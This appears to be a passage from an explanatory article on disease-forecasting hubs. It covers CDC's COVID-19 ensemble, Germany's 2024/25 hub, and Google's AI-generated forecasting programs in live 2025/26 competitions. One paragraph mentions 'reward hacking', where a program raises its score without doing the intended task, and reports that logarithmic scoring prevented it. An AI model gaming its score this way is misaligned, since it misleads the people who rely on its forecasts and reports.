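CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics now coordinates the hub. Teams predict weekly admissions for the current week and the next three, with at least 23 quantiles for each prediction. CDC publishes the median ensemble. In CDC's own comparison of national forecasts, the ensemble's weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, was consistently low compared with the individual models' scores, both 9 and 23 days ahead.

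In mid-October 2026, 12 groups contributed 13 forecasts of hospital admissions. For the week ending 24 October, the ensemble predicted about 3,600 US admissions, with a 95% interval from 2,500 to 5,800. The latest count was 3,800, so the interval ranged from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a half within two weeks. The forecast was this imprecise even in a quiet month, and CDC warns that the ensemble may miss rapid changes.

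The latest counts also remain a weak point, because fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for that week in 31 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. In February 2026, CDC added forecasts of the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19 to the page. These visits tend to rise and fall one to two weeks before admissions, so they could provide some of the early warning that case counts once did.

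### The 2024/25 season

Some results for 2024/25 come from Google's backtest, which used revised data in its comparison with the hub. But the hub's teams had submitted their forecasts in real time, so this problem doesn't affect their scores against the hub's own baseline. Aygün and colleagues report that three outside models did worse than the baseline, as did nine of the programs that Google's system generated, even though those programs had the later data. The automated search evidently produced bad forecasting programs as well as good ones, so the choice among them was important.

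Germany ran a live forecasting hub the same winter. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports on eight models for visits to general practitioners and for hospital stays with severe respiratory infections. Both targets cover several diseases, not only COVID-19.

All the German series were subject to revision, and the forecasters first estimated the missing reports with a nowcast. The nowcasts worked well overall, although the Christmas break pushed some too high in early January. The forecasts that followed were mostly well calibrated, and most models beat simple benchmarks.

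The peak was still hard to predict. Many models predicted a curve that was too flat and peaked too early. For the hospital series, they put the peak in late January, but it came in mid-February. The ensemble was among the best forecasters but did not consistently beat the single models. Even with live nowcasts and a familiar season, the forecasters had the same trouble with turning points as the COVID-19 case hubs.

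### Google's live forecasts in 2025/26

Google then tested its system in real time, which its backtest had not done. According to Google Research, it submitted weekly flu forecasts for every US state from November 2025, and late that year it joined the COVID-19 hub and CDC's new hub for RSV (respiratory syncytial virus). Like all hub entries, these forecasts had to rely on the counts available each week.

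Martinson and colleagues report that Google's ensemble of AI-written models consistently matched or outperformed CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier backtest, confirm that the ensemble topped all three leaderboards and call its live performance convincing. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) assessed flu forecasts from academic, industry and government teams. Shamsi (2026), in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, reports that Google's model ranked first for hospital admissions.

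Shamsi co-wrote Martinson and colleagues' paper, as did Nicholas Reich, who runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards. Hub forecasts are dated and outsiders can score them again, so their involvement is less of a concern than it would be if the scores depended on private judgement. Bracher and Funk also had good reason to scrutinise the result.

Martinson and colleagues also used past data to test which parts of the system's design mattered. Scoring programs on a logarithmic scale prevented "reward hacking", in which a program raises its score without doing the intended task. On the ordinary scale, a program could gain more from a small improvement in California than from sound forecasts in several small states. An automated judge checked that programs meant to follow an epidemiological theory did so. Because these experiments were retrospective, they don't add to the system's record of live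 forecasts.

The system led three rankings in one season, which is strong evidence that it can compete with expert teams. But these results don't show how large its lead would be in another year. Bracher and Funk note that models' relative performance can change markedly over time.

### Why spring 2020 was harder

Forecasters in 2025/26 could train on several earlier waves, and hospitals must now report every week in a common format. US teams in March 2020 did not have CDC's national series of admissions, which begins in August 2020. A modeller that spring often had only a few weeks of local numbers and no archive of past revisions.

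Growth was also much faster. In England, daily admissions rose from 1,178 on 2 December 2020 to 1,880 two weeks later, so a forecast of no change would have been 37% too low. New York's governor said infections were nearly doubling every three days in March 2020. If admissions doubled every three days, they would grow 25-fold in two weeks, and a forecast of no change would be 96% too low. When growth is that fast, an error in the growth rate that would hardly matter in a slow seasonal wave can make the forecast wrong by several times the true number.

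Policy also changed faster than it normally does during a flu season. COVID-19 forecasters had to guess whether the government would close schools and shops the following week, and how closures would affect the spread of a new virus.

Of the diseases in the 2025/26 test, RSV was the closest to a new one, because the system had little past admissions data to learn from. Martinson and colleagues call this a "cold start" and report that the system handled it successfully. But forecasters could draw on decades of knowledge about RSV's winter season and its patients, whereas in March 2020 they didn't know whether COVID-19 was seasonal.
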